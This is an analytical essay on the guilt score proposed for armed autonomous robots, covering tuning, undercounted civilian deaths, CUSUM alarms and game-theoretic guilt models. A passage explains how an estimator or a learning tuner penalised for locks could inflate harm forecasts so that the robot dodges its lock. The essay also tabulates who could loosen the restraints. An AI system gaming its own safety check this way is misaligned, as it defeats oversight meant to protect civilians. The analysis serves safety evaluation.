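How often a robot ends up locked and waiting for reviewers depends on about fifteen numbers. The demonstration needed four weights for kinds of harm, three necessity factors, three margins for error, the deduction θ, a threshold for each of three weapon classes and the guilt limit, along with a rule for turning a complaint into points. Arkin and colleagues chose their values arbitrarily. They compare the size of this parameter space to that of many control systems, and suggest that engineers could set many of the values by simulation or by "a reinforcement learning mechanism yet to be developed".

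The comparison with control systems is incomplete because nobody has said what a well-adjusted guilt score should achieve. An engineer who adjusts a thermostat, by contrast, knows how warm the room should be.

### What tuning would aim at

A reinforcement learning program would move towards the settings that earned the most reward, but somebody has to choose the reward. If it depended only on avoiding civilian deaths, the best guilt limit would be so low that the robot never fired, while a reward for destroying targets alone would make it best to have no limit. A mixed reward, such as one point for each target destroyed minus λ points for each civilian killed, would produce something in between. But λ sets how many targets a civilian's life is worth, and a simulation can't determine that. Somebody would still have to make an arbitrary choice, but of λ instead of the weights. This would be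 progress, because people can argue about one number whose meaning they understand.

Engineers could also tune the adaptor to raise a weapon's score in the readiness rating scheme that Arkin and colleagues are developing for DARPA. A military lawyer defines the minimum that counts as legal compliance, and scores above 1 show the percentage by which a weapon improves on it. The rating combines the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's capabilities and its conduct in simulation. But the scheme also uses letters for ethical abilities, which an optimizer could not weigh against the numbers.

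A more modest aim is to use the guilt limit as an alarm for faulty robots. A good alarm goes off quickly for a faulty robot and seldom for a sound one. Suppose, using invented rates, that a sound robot unexpectedly kills one civilian in 1 attack out of 100, and a faulty one in 1 out of 10. The table shows how often each robot would lose all its weapons during a mission of ten attacks, using the placeholder weights and a limit of 100, with θ and the operator's term set to zero. Arkin and colleagues did not publish this calculation or any of the others below.

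| Importance of the mission | Unforeseen deaths that take the score past 100 | Sound robots locked | Faulty robots locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.4% | 26% |
| Medium | 3 | 0.01% | 7% |
| High | 4 | 0.0002% | 1.3% |

On a mission of medium importance, 93% of the faulty robots would finish without reaching the limit, although some would have lost their bombs along the way. By this test the placeholders are very lenient, since they almost never lock a sound robot but miss most of the faulty ones. How far to lower the limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A robot locked wrongly may leave soldiers without support, and a faulty robot that keeps its weapons will probably kill more people. Weighing those harms is still a value judgement, but a commander could make it knowingly.

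These numbers would be hard to tune automatically even if everyone agreed on the aim. On a medium-importance mission, if attacks cause no other unforeseen harm, the third unpermitted death locks the robot at any weight from 44 to 65 for such deaths. A learning program could make small changes to the weight with no effect on the result until one of them suddenly allowed or prevented another death.

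The tuner would also need a lot of data. If unforeseen deaths follow 1 attack in 100, measuring that rate to within about 10% requires observing roughly 100 deaths. Nobody could justify gathering that data in a real war to adjust a parameter, so the tuning would have to rely on simulation.

### What the placeholder weights imply

The deaths in that table are all unforeseen. The weights treat a death very differently if the robot predicted it and the target was important enough to permit it:

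| Importance of the mission | Points for an unforeseen death | Most points for a foreseen, permitted death | Foreseen deaths needed to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | 1 | 101 |
| Medium | 38.25 | 0.75 | 134 |
| High | 25.5 | 0.5 | 201 |

Even the last column overstates the effect of foreseen deaths, because they count only if something else goes wrong in the same attack. On a strict reading of the trigger rule, a robot that correctly predicted every death could kill any number of people and still score zero.

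The weights also imply how different harms compare. A foreseen death adds 1 point, a badly misjudged building adds 25, and an unforeseen death adds 51. Two such buildings therefore count almost as much as one unforeseen death.

These rates are placeholders, so they don't represent the designers' moral views. But carefully chosen weights could look just as strange if their purpose was to detect faults. Buildings don't move, so when a bomb wrecks one that the robot had predicted would survive, something has almost certainly gone wrong with the robot or its weapon. When the bomb kills a passer-by, the cause may be bad luck. Evidence about faults might therefore justify giving the building more points than the person, which would be indefensible in a measure of guilt. The designers would have to decide whether the score should detect faults or measure guilt before they could set the weights.

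The necessity factor raises the same difficulty. A bad estimate is equally good evidence of a faulty estimator whether or not the mission matters, so there is no reason for an alarm to discount it. There may be a reason to tolerate more risk when a lot depends on the robot, but the commander could do this openly by raising the limit. Within one mission, multiplying every incident by 0.75 has the same effect on the final lock as raising the limit from 100 to about 133. After an important mission, however, the reduced score could mislead anyone who uses it to judge the robot without realising that the software has marked down its errors.

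### Whether foreseen deaths should count

There is a good case for leaving foreseen deaths out of the guilt score, because the governor already accounts for them when it permits an attack. Suppose one robot correctly predicts a single death in each of ten permitted attacks, while another predicts none in its ten attacks and kills three people. The second robot should be taken out of service, even though the first has killed more people. A score that rose with every death would also lock the robots with the hardest missions first, however well they performed.

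The argument against leaving foreseen deaths out of the guilt score is that the score is the only running total of harm in the design, so nobody adds those deaths up. The governor assesses each attack separately. If a robot makes forty attacks and each kills one civilian as predicted, every death may be proportionate to its own target. But a commander who would have accepted any one of those attacks might well have refused the forty together if he had seen the total.

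American forces fighting Islamic State also judged proportionality one attack at a time. Azmat Khan's 2021 New York Times analysis of military assessments, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes the procedure. An expected civilian toll counted as proportional if the officer in charge reasonably believed it was and if it did not exceed a "noncombatant cutoff value". That cutoff could rule out a target, but it did not limit the total toll of a campaign.

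The robot should keep two totals, because combining them in one score makes both harder to interpret. The guilt score can still be used to detect bad predictions, and a separate count can track civilian deaths, foreseen or not. When that count reaches a number the commander has chosen, the robot can stop and ask him whether to continue.

### How well armies count the dead

All of this assumes that the robot knows whom it has killed. The record of human damage assessment gives little reason to expect that it will. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, compared official figures with what they found on the ground in northern Iraq. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had struck in three areas while Islamic State held them. They interviewed witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes.

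Khan and Gopal found that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own count, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had, or 1 in 157. In the centre of Qaiyara, a town south of Mosul, Khan and Gopal counted 43 civilians killed in 13 air strikes. The coalition acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none.

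The comparison is imperfect because it sets three heavily bombed areas against a whole country, and Khan and Gopal could not always be sure whose aircraft had dropped a bomb. But the result holds even for the 30 sites that Air Force analysts matched, to within 50 metres, to strikes in their own log. Six of those 30 strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total.

At these rates, the guilt score would lock a robot's weapons far too late. A robot might unexpectedly kill one civilian in every fifth attack but, like the coalition, record such a death only once in 157 attacks. On missions of medium importance, with the placeholder weights and no reset between missions, it should lock after 15 attacks on average. It would instead lock after 471, having killed about 94 civilians.

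Much of the problem comes from relying on aerial video, which often misses people indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. According to the investigation on the Pulitzer Prizes page, officials regularly dismissed reports of civilian deaths because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too brief to be conclusive. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took for Islamic State positions at Tokhar in northern Syria and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had killed more than 120 villagers. A robot using the same assessment would have recorded a successful attack and no guilt.

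Other comparisons show smaller gaps in the same direction. Airwars, a London organisation that collects reports of civilian deaths, has tracked at least 8,198 from the coalition's actions, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437. The coalition's former commander dismissed such counts as based on scant information from questionable sources. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the United States admitted killing 20 civilians in Afghanistan during 2020, while the United Nations mission counted 89 killed by international forces. The great majority of those forces, though not all, were American.

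If a robot's assessments detect only one unforeseen death in five, the designers have to adjust for the four they miss. Dividing the guilt limit by five would lower it from 100 to 20, and the first recorded death would then lock the robot, however important the mission was. The simple rule of stopping after one unforeseen death looks much less strict when one recorded death probably means that several occurred.

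A simulation can easily hide this problem, because the software records what happens to every simulated civilian. Engineers who tuned the weights with that complete count would set them far too leniently for the field. To avoid this, they would have to withhold simulated deaths from the robot about as often as real assessments miss actual ones.

Armies also sometimes count too many deaths. In one report, the Pentagon acknowledged 50 past civilian deaths in 11 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Intercept (2021) checked the strikes with Airwars and found that US aircraft had not carried out nine of them. The recorded location of a strike can also be wrong. Coalition analysts told Khan and Gopal that an attack on Qaiyara's water plant was probably not theirs, because their nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. But the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. If several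 robots and piloted aircraft worked over the same town, errors like these could add deaths caused by one machine to another's score.

### Deaths that come to light late

Accurate counts can also arrive too late to be useful. On 22 August 2008, American and Afghan forces attacked the village of Azizabad in Afghanistan with gunship support. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a first US-led inquiry recognised six civilian deaths, and that a second, published on 8 October, found 33, including at least 12 children. If a robot had predicted six deaths, its forecast would have seemed accurate until the second inquiry was published, almost seven weeks after the attack.

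One of the cases Khan and Gopal followed took longer. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul, believing they were an Islamic State facility, and killed four people. Coalition staff judged within six weeks that the report of civilian deaths was credible, but an "administrative oversight" kept the case out of the public tally. Fifteen months passed before the coalition confirmed the strike to the journalists.

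A robot would have finished many missions in that time. In the published design, the score covers a single mission, and Arkin and colleagues give no rule for a death discovered after the mission ends. If nobody can add that death to a later score, the adaptor will not respond to the errors that were hardest to detect. Deaths discovered late should be added to the robot's current score, and the lock should apply at once if they take the score past the limit.

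### A robot that expects the worst

The adaptor compares actual harm with a forecast, so a robot can also avoid guilt by overestimating the harm it will cause. With the placeholder weights, two unforeseen deaths on a mission of medium importance add 39 or 76.5 points. If the target permits three deaths and the robot predicts three, two deaths add nothing, even though that forecast was also wrong.

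Pessimistic forecasts make the governor stricter where a target permits no civilian deaths, because it will then block the attack. But where the target permits three, the governor lets the attack go ahead, and the high forecast prevents the adaptor from reacting afterwards. A robot that always predicted three deaths would therefore be cautious about unimportant targets but register almost no guilt when it attacked important ones. It would also be worse at choosing weapons, because the governor looks for the option with the least predicted harm, and every option would have the same forecast.

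This could happen without bad intent. Engineers whose robots kept locking would find it easier to raise the forecasts than to make them accurate, and a learning program that could adjust the estimator would learn to do the same if each lock reduced its reward.

To catch such a robot, engineers would have to check for both overestimates and underestimates over many attacks. A robot that predicts 300 deaths in 100 attacks and causes 20 has a bad estimator. But engineers would need a reliable count of the dead before correcting it. If damage assessments miss most of the dead, a robot with accurate forecasts will look too pessimistic, and lowering its forecasts would make it more dangerous.

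### A score that can fall

Factories have long dealt with a problem like the adaptor's. A machine that works properly still turns out an occasional bad part, and the manager wants to know when it has begun to turn out too many. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this, the cumulative-sum test. Like the guilt score, it adds up bad results and raises an alarm at a limit. But it also subtracts a fixed allowance, k, each time:

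S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + x_n − k)

S_n is the total after result n, and x_n is the badness of that result. Good results lower the total, but never below zero, so a machine cannot build up credit that hides a later fault.

For a robot, x_n could be 38.25 points for an attack that unexpectedly kills one civilian on a mission of medium importance, and 0 for a clean attack. With the invented rates used earlier, the sound robot averages about 0.4 points per attack and the faulty one about 3.8. The allowance, k, should lie between these figures. If k is 1.5, one death raises the total from zero to 36.75, and 25 clean attacks bring it back to zero. Three deaths take the total past 100 if they occur within nine attacks, but not if they are spread over a hundred.

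The next table compares this test with the designers' running total. It shows the average number of attacks before each robot passes 100, if every death is recorded immediately and the chance of a death is the same in every attack.

| Rule | Sound robot (1 death in 100 attacks) | Faulty robot (1 death in 10 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, never reset | 300 | 30 |
| Running total, reset after every four attacks | About 1 million | About 1,080 |
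| Cumulative sum with k = 1.5 | About 15,600 | About 43 |

A total that never resets will eventually lock every robot. The sound robot passes the limit after 300 attacks on average, even though it is not getting any worse, so the lock partly measures length of service. If the score returns to zero after every mission of four attacks, even the faulty robot is rarely locked. It passes the limit in about 1 mission out of 270, and by then it has killed about 108 people on average. The sound robot passes the limit in about 4 missions per million, because three of its four attacks would have to go wrong.

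The cumulative sum separates the two robots far better. It takes slightly longer than the permanent total to catch the faulty one, so about one more person dies on average, but it keeps a sound robot in service about fifty times longer. It also doesn't depend on where one mission ends and the next begins.

Page's test can fit the designers' rule that weapons stay off once the robot has lost them, if the score falls only while the robot remains below a threshold and each lock stays in place until a review. Subtracting the same allowance for every attack is a harder problem, because clean attacks in open country would offset misjudged blasts in narrow streets. The allowance should therefore depend on the risk of each attack. Engineers would have to get that risk from a source other than the robot's own estimator, because an estimator that overstated risk would make the allowance too large.

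Setting the allowance also means deciding how many accidental deaths are normal, and the past rate is a poor guide. In more than half of the cases the American military accepted as credible, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was fired. According to Khan's investigation, officials often described these deaths as unavoidable accidents, but a wider camera view or additional drones might have prevented many of them. An engineer who used the existing rate as the allowance would be programming the robot to treat those deaths as normal.

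The table also rests on the false assumption that errors are independent. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who has studied civilian casualties for years, told PBS that the same patterns recur because the military's procedures contain systemic flaws. A robot with a systemic flaw might perform well for months, then wrongly kill people in attack after attack when it moved to a different kind of town. The cumulative sum would respond quickly to such a run, but if the robot's score were reset to zero before each short mission, it might never reflect the run.

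### Ten robots with ten scores

Shared flaws matter even more in a fleet. Suppose ten robots with the same faulty software are on missions of medium importance, each with its own score and no resets. With the placeholder weights, each robot can unexpectedly kill two people without reaching its limit, so the fleet could kill twenty before any robot locks. If the deaths are spread randomly across the robots, the first lock comes after about ten deaths on average.

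If the robots shared one running total, the third death anywhere in the fleet would lock all ten. That would make a faulty fleet much safer, but it would also lock a sound fleet after 300 attacks, or about 30 per robot. Raising the shared limit from 100 to 1,000 would stop most of these false alarms, but a faulty fleet could then kill 26 people before it locked.

Page's test works better for a fleet because it subtracts an allowance for each attack, whichever robot makes it. With k at 1.5, a sum shared by all the robots would stop the faulty fleet after about 43 attacks in total, or fewer than five per robot, by which time four or five people would have died. A fleet without the fault would make about 15,600 attacks between false alarms.

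A shared score is suitable only for faults that the robots have in common. If one robot in a fleet of ten has a bent camera mount, the clean records of the other nine will dilute the evidence of its fault, and locking the whole fleet would restrict nine robots that work properly. Each robot therefore needs its own score in addition to the shared one.

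## Whether a guilt variable produces restraint

Better weights and shared scores are useful only if a guilt score leads robots to kill fewer people by mistake. To find out, researchers would have to run the same robot on the same simulated missions with and without the score, and count the mistaken deaths and the targets destroyed. They could not judge by the score, because a designer can lower it just by changing the weights.

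Even a clear fall in deaths would not show that the guilt variable caused it. A counter that stops the robot at three unforeseen deaths might save just as many people. A robot that lost its weapons at random moments would also kill fewer people, because it would fire less. The guilt variable is worth having only if it does better than both.

The choice of missions could determine the result. With the placeholder weights, a robot on a mission of medium importance reaches its limit at the third unforeseen death. If a faulty robot unexpectedly kills one civilian in 1 attack out of 10, and we ignore any effect of losing its bombs before that limit, it would kill an average of 1 person in ten attacks without the lock and 0.985 with it, or about 1.5% fewer. In forty attacks, the average would be 4 deaths without the lock and 2.7 with it, or about a third fewer.

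The plain counter would do exactly as well as the guilt score in both cases, because every death adds the same 38.25 points to the score. The score could do better than the counter only on missions that also included wrecked buildings, complaints or other kinds of error.

The rotorcraft simulation included none of these comparisons. Other researchers have given much simpler software agents something they call guilt, and the same standard applies to their results.

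### Guilt in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues gave small programs a guilt level and a threshold, an idea they took from Arkin and Ulam's adaptor. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the main example, both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but over ten rounds two players who always cooperate get 10 points each, while two who always defect get none.

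Each agent has a guilt level, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it counts as wrong. When g reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can accept a guilt cost, γ, to lower g by 1. This cost represents an apology or self-punishment, and the other player gains nothing from it. In the main version, G is either 0, so that the agent accepts the cost after its first wrong, or infinite, so that it never does.

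This produces four kinds of behaviour (the labels are simplified):

- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Guiltless defectors always defect and never pay.
- Unreformed defectors pay for their defections but keep defecting.
- Reformers defect in the first round, pay once, and then cooperate.

The simulated population has 100 agents, which copy each other rather than plan. An agent compares its average payoff, f_A, with another agent's, f_B, and copies that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(f_A − f_B)). If the other agent's average is one point higher, this probability is 73%. Occasionally, an agent switches strategy at random.

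Pereira and colleagues first tried a version in which every defection adds guilt, whatever the other player does. Guiltless defectors took over however large the guilt penalty was. In a second version, which they call *social guilt*, a defection adds guilt only if the other player cooperated or visibly took a penalty for its own defection. A defector that guilt can reform therefore takes no penalty when it meets a guiltless defector, and it keeps defecting.

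The table gives each player's total over ten rounds when γ is 1.1, calculated from the published payoffs.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer and guiltless defector, non-social guilt | −10.1 | 18 |
| Reformer and guiltless defector, social guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Two reformers | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Reformer and unreformed defector | −10.1 | 7 |
| Two unreformed defectors | −11 | −11 |

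With non-social guilt, the reformer cooperates for nine rounds with a partner that exploits it every time. Social guilt removes that loss, so reformers can prosper by cooperating with each other.

The guilt cost still has to lie within a certain range. Pereira and colleagues show that reformers have the advantage over both kinds of defector when:

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

Here b is what a player's cooperation gives its partner, c is what the player gives up by cooperating, and Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, γ must be between 1 and 9. If the penalty guilt imposes is too small, unreformed defectors can show remorse and go on exploiting reformers, and if it is too large, reformers lose out to guiltless defectors.

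Reformers did worse in the full simulation than this range suggests. They were the most common type only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5, or between 1 and 5 when b was four times c. The guilt penalty that limits the number of defectors also helps plain cooperators, who never incur it and so earn more than reformers. Once cooperators have spread, guiltless defectors can exploit them.

Pereira and colleagues also tested thresholds above zero, which reduce the upper limit on γ to (Ω − G − 1)(b − c). If G is 3, two reformers defect for four rounds before cooperating, and γ must be between 1 and 6. If G is 8, no value of γ works. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold where reformers were still close to their greatest numbers.

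These results are informative about which kinds of guilt can survive competition, but they are weak evidence that guilt restrains anyone. Reformers stop defecting because the researchers defined them that way. Unreformed defectors never stop, even though they have the same threshold and incur the same penalty.

The guilt cost does help the population as a whole. If γ were zero, unreformed defectors would have the advantage over reformers, so the cost has an effect here that merely counting wrongs would not. But the model leaves out tit-for-tat, a well-known and much simpler strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It would be a fair rival to guilt. With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players would earn 10 points each over ten rounds, compared with 7.9 for two reformers, and a tit-for-tat player would lose only 1 point against a guiltless defector.

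*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and excluded simulations of how ethics emerges, such as evolutionary algorithms "without any validation". By that standard, the guilt models do not count as tests of an ethical machine. They are more useful for finding conditions under which guilt fails.

### Guilt among neighbours

Social guilt takes effort because an agent has to find out what its partner did and whether the partner took a penalty for it. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models this effort as a social cost, γ_s. Non-social agents look only at their own conduct and so avoid this cost, but guiltless defectors can exploit them.

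When any agent can meet any other, the two kinds of guilt undermine each other. Non-social reformers have the advantage over social ones because they save the social cost. Guiltless defectors then take over from the non-social reformers, and social reformers can in turn displace the defectors. The last step works only if:

γ + (Ω + 1)γ_s < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, this condition becomes γ + 11γ_s < 9. Since γ must also exceed 1 to keep unreformed defectors down, the social cost γ_s can be at most about 0.7. In these simulations, non-social guilt died out, and social guilt did best when the social cost was small and γ was close to c.

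Cimpeanu and colleagues then let each agent play with and copy only its neighbours. They placed 900 agents on a square grid, with four neighbours each. They also built networks of 1,000 agents with four connections on average, in which a few agents had many more. Each simulation ran for a million steps.

On the grid, with b = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8, a much wider range than when all agents could meet. Non-social guilt also survived in some cases. It did best in the networks with hubs, where it became common at b = 4 and raised cooperation above the level on the grid. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters there, so most of their partners cooperated and defectors had fewer chances to exploit them.

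Some of this cooperation comes from clustering rather than guilt, because clusters also protect plain cooperators. At b = 4, these cooperators dominated the grid over a wide range of costs. For some of the networks with hubs, Cimpeanu and colleagues plot the cooperation that the network produces by itself. This is the right baseline for judging guilt, because a comparison with a population in which everybody meets would mistake the effect of the clusters for an effect of guilt.

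This research appeared in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025). Science News, in *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, compared the model's agents to characters in the computer game The Sims, "but much, much simpler". The comparison is apt because each agent has only a few fixed rules and a payoff.

### Agents that learn to avoid guilt

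The adaptor has no guilt aversion, but Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues built a version of it into agents that learn from rewards (*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The agents play the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. In one version, each hunter gets 40 points if they catch the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts a hare, that hunter gets 30 and the one waiting for the stag gets nothing.

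Without guilt, the game has two stable outcomes in which neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both can hunt the stag or both can hunt hares. Hunting the stag pays more but is riskier, so ordinary learners may settle for hares. Nguyen and colleagues reduce an agent's reward whenever its partner gets less than the agent thinks the partner expected:

r_i* = r_i − θ × max(0, φ_j − r_j)

The agent's own reward is r_i, its partner's is r_j, and φ_j is what the agent believes the partner expected. The sensitivity θ sets how many points the agent loses for each point of disappointment. To estimate φ_j, the agent tracks how likely the partner is to hunt the stag and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so.

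Suppose it puts both probabilities at 90%. The partner's expected reward is then:

(0.81 × 40) + (0.09 × 30) + (0.09 × 0) + (0.01 × 20) = 35.3

If the agent hunts a hare and leaves the partner with nothing, it loses 35.3θ points. Nguyen and colleagues tested a θ of 200, which lowers the agent's reward from 30 to −7,030. They prove that when the partner expects at least 30 points, any θ above 2 makes hunting the stag together the only stable outcome, so the value they tested is a hundred times this threshold.

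The penalty also depends on high expectations. If the agent puts both probabilities at 10%, φ_j is only 19.3. Two agents with these beliefs can both hunt hares and get 20 points without disappointing anybody, so guilt does not lead them to stop hunting hares.

In the first experiment, agents played this game for 500 time steps. All of them had the guilt penalty, but only some updated their beliefs about what their partner expected. Those agents cooperated more, especially when both players started out unlikely to hunt the stag.

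A second experiment put two agents on a grid of four squares by four, with a moving stag and stationary hares. Catching the stag together earned each agent 4 points, and two agents that caught hares at the same time got 2 each. An agent that caught a hare alone got 3 and its partner got nothing. Nguyen and colleagues compared four kinds of learner:

| Learner | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Failed to learn to cooperate |
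| Inequity-averse | For unequal rewards | Learned to cooperate, but more slowly than both guilt-averse learners when they started near the hares |
| Guilt-averse, fixed beliefs about the partner's expectations | For disappointing the partner | Learned to cooperate |
| Guilt-averse, updated beliefs | For disappointing the partner | Learned to cooperate fastest when starting near the hares |

When the agents started near the stag, the three kinds with a social penalty performed about equally well.

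The researchers also tried a larger game in which agents could collect treasure alone for 10 points or kill a dangerous beast for 300. They added guilt aversion and beliefs about other agents to an existing learning method, and the agents learned to attack the beast together sooner than agents using the existing method alone.

This is better evidence than the evolutionary models provide. The agents learned the change of conduct from their rewards instead of having it programmed in, and the ordinary learners on the grid show what happens without the penalty. But the researchers measured cooperation in a hunt, where leaving a partner with nothing is only a loss in a game. That tells us little about whether an agent would avoid killing people.

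The experiments also lack a simple penalty to compare with guilt. The inequity-averse learners come closest, and their success suggests that a penalty need not involve guilt to work. By the logic of the proof, an even simpler penalty, which the researchers did not test, should also work. Suppose an agent loses θ points for every point by which its partner falls short of 40. In the game with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0, any θ above 2 again makes hunting the stag together the only stable outcome. This agent would need no beliefs about other minds, and its penalty would apply even if its partner expected little.

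### Before and after the harm

The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use resembles the adaptor's. Both compare what happened with what was expected and exclude results that are better than expected. The adaptor uses the robot's own forecast, while the learning agent uses its estimate of its partner's expectations. The adaptor takes weapons away without changing how much the robot values its attacks, but the learning agent comes to value the harmful choice less.

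That lets a trained agent avoid the harm beforehand, so this counts as guilt aversion. But during training, the penalty comes only after the partner has lost out, so the agent has to disappoint partners before it learns not to. This does no damage in a simulated hunt, but an armed robot would have to do all of this learning in simulation.

A robot could also calculate its expected guilt before an attack. It would need the probability of deaths as well as the single figure the adaptor uses as a forecast, because a forecast of no deaths gives an expected guilt of zero. With the placeholder weights, a 2% chance of killing one passer-by on a mission of medium importance gives an expected guilt of 0.02 × 38.25 = 0.765 points. A 10% chance gives 3.825 points. The ethical governor could then choose the safer attack, or reject both if their expected guilt exceeded some limit.

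This would address LaGrandeur's complaint that artificial guilt starts only after an atrocity. But the calculation would work just as well if it were called expected civilian deaths. It would also miss any danger that the robot's estimator did not account for, whereas the adaptor can at least respond to such an error afterwards.

### Mechanical guilt

In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that corrects a machine's actions before the machine carries them out. They worry that several machines can each make sensible decisions that are dangerous in combination. They criticise ethical governors for judging actions one at a time and want to regulate a whole course of behaviour.

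The filter needs a list of measurable rules, such as a minimum distance between robots. At each step, the system calculates a deviation, D_t, which is zero if the machine meets every rule. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of the amounts by which the machine breaks them. Mechanical guilt is the total of these deviations over time:

G_T = D_0 + γD_1 + γ²D_2 + … + γ^T D_T

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, not the guilt cost from the prisoner's dilemma. The filter then chooses an action, u, that minimises:

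‖u − u_base‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term measures how far the new action is from the machine's planned action, u_base. Ψ(u) is the deviation the new action would produce, and η determines how strongly the filter corrects that deviation.

Batzorig and colleagues prove three main properties. The deviation is zero exactly when the machine meets all the rules. A best corrected action always exists if the rules vary smoothly enough and the set of possible actions is bounded and includes its limits. If a machine plans optimally over a period, a stronger penalty for deviations never increases its expected guilt. This last property holds for a penalty on any quantity, and guilt in the theorem is just the quantity being penalized, so the result is not proof of restraint.

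Their main test simulated four agents that moved towards separate goals across a shared space. A near-collision meant that two agents came closer than 0.15 units. The results are averages over 200 runs:

| Rules used by the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Rules for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
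| Also rules for each pair of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also a rule against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The full filter cut near-collisions by 87% and lowered task completion by about five percentage points. This is a proper comparison with the same agents without the filter, and it measures behaviour as well as guilt. The second row shows that rules covering each agent alone hardly helped, because near-collisions happen between agents.

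Accumulated guilt did not produce this result, because the running total, G_T, never enters the filter's formula. The filter uses the deviation that the next action would cause, so deleting G_T from the software would not change how the agents move. The experiment supports penalising dangerous proximity, and the guilt score only records how much of that proximity remained. An adaptor-style test would need to compare a filter that becomes stricter as the total rises with one of fixed strength.

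The total is also a flawed record of violations, because any discount factor below 1 gives later ones less weight. With a factor of 0.95, a violation at step 50 adds only about 8% as much guilt as an equally bad one at the start. This is backwards for an armed robot, because its latest mistakes are usually the best evidence of its present condition. Setting the factor to 1 would fix this by giving equally bad violations equal weight.

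Batzorig and colleagues also describe an ideal in which expected guilt approaches zero as the machine keeps operating. By their definition, total guilt can never fall, so it can approach zero only if the machine never breaks a rule. A more realistic aim would be for the average guilt per step to fall.

They acknowledge that they have not compared their filter with ethical governors or other safety filters, and make this a priority for future research. Until somebody makes that comparison, there is no reason to think a filter described in terms of conscience works better than ordinary collision avoidance.

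### What carries over to an armed robot

The evolutionary models leave out harm done by mistake, which is mainly what the adaptor responds to. Their agents defect on purpose and, as Cimpeanu and colleagues state, never by mistake. A robot can't choose to stop making mistakes the way a reformer can stop defecting when its rules require it.

In the games, guilt also disappears when agents find a more successful strategy to copy, but a robot with the adaptor keeps its guilt score as long as people leave the software installed, however badly the score affects its results. The games may describe armies better than they describe robots, because a commander who sees that unrestricted robots destroy more targets may prefer them.

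Enemies could still exploit a robot's guilt by putting civilians in its line of fire. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents avoid exploitation by feeling no guilt towards partners who defect without remorse. Pereira and colleagues think this agrees with common sense, and they call war "a case in point", since guilt for harming somebody makes sense only if that person is not trying to harm you.

This would be a bad rule for the adaptor. In the game, retaliation hurts the player that defected, but in war it could kill civilians instead of the people hiding behind them. If a robot stopped counting civilian deaths because the enemy showed no remorse, it would punish civilians for the enemy's conduct, and it would be least restrained where they were already in the most danger. The duty to protect civilians doesn't depend on how the enemy behaves, so a non-social guilt score is the right kind for the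 adaptor, even though it loses in the game.

Guilt aversion based on other people's expectations would also work badly in war. A family that has lived under bombing for months may expect any approaching drone to attack. An agent that felt guilty only about treating them worse than they expected would have little reason to hold back. A fixed penalty for harming civilians avoids this problem.

The training method is the most useful thing to take from the learning agents. Engineers could penalise simulated civilian deaths heavily and compare the resulting robot with one trained without the penalty, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their hunters. They should include a plain penalty for each death alongside any more elaborate form of guilt. The filter that Batzorig and colleagues tested also suggests penalising the harm directly. A guilt score that left out how several robots' attacks combine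 could miss the resulting harm, just as the rules for single agents missed near-collisions.

All of these experiments gave the software information that a robot in combat would lack. Players in the prisoner's dilemma know who defected. Nguyen and colleagues assume that their agents can see whether each policy was cooperative, and the filter in the collision test uses the agents' positions. The tests of the ethical governor also supplied such information in advance, as Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

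To apply to war, a test would have to hide some deaths from the robot and report others late, as happens in real damage assessments. Researchers could then compare the guilt score with a plain counter and a random lock under the same conditions. The score might do better than the counter, because a wrecked building or a complaint could reveal a fault while the deaths remained hidden. But it might do no better if the bad sensor that missed the people also missed the damage.

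## Who sets the limits and who answers for the deaths

Even a guilt score that passed such tests would restrain a robot only as far as the people who control its settings allowed. Several people do, and each could weaken the restraint in a different way:

| Setting | Who controls it | How they could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, margins for error and θ | Designer | Count each death or wrecked building for less |
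| Guilt limit | Designer or commander | Raise it |
| Necessity factor | Commander, by judging how important the mission is | Grade the mission as more important |
| Criticism of the robot | Operators and other friendly personnel | Keep complaints to themselves |
| Override | Operator and his superior | Lift the lock |

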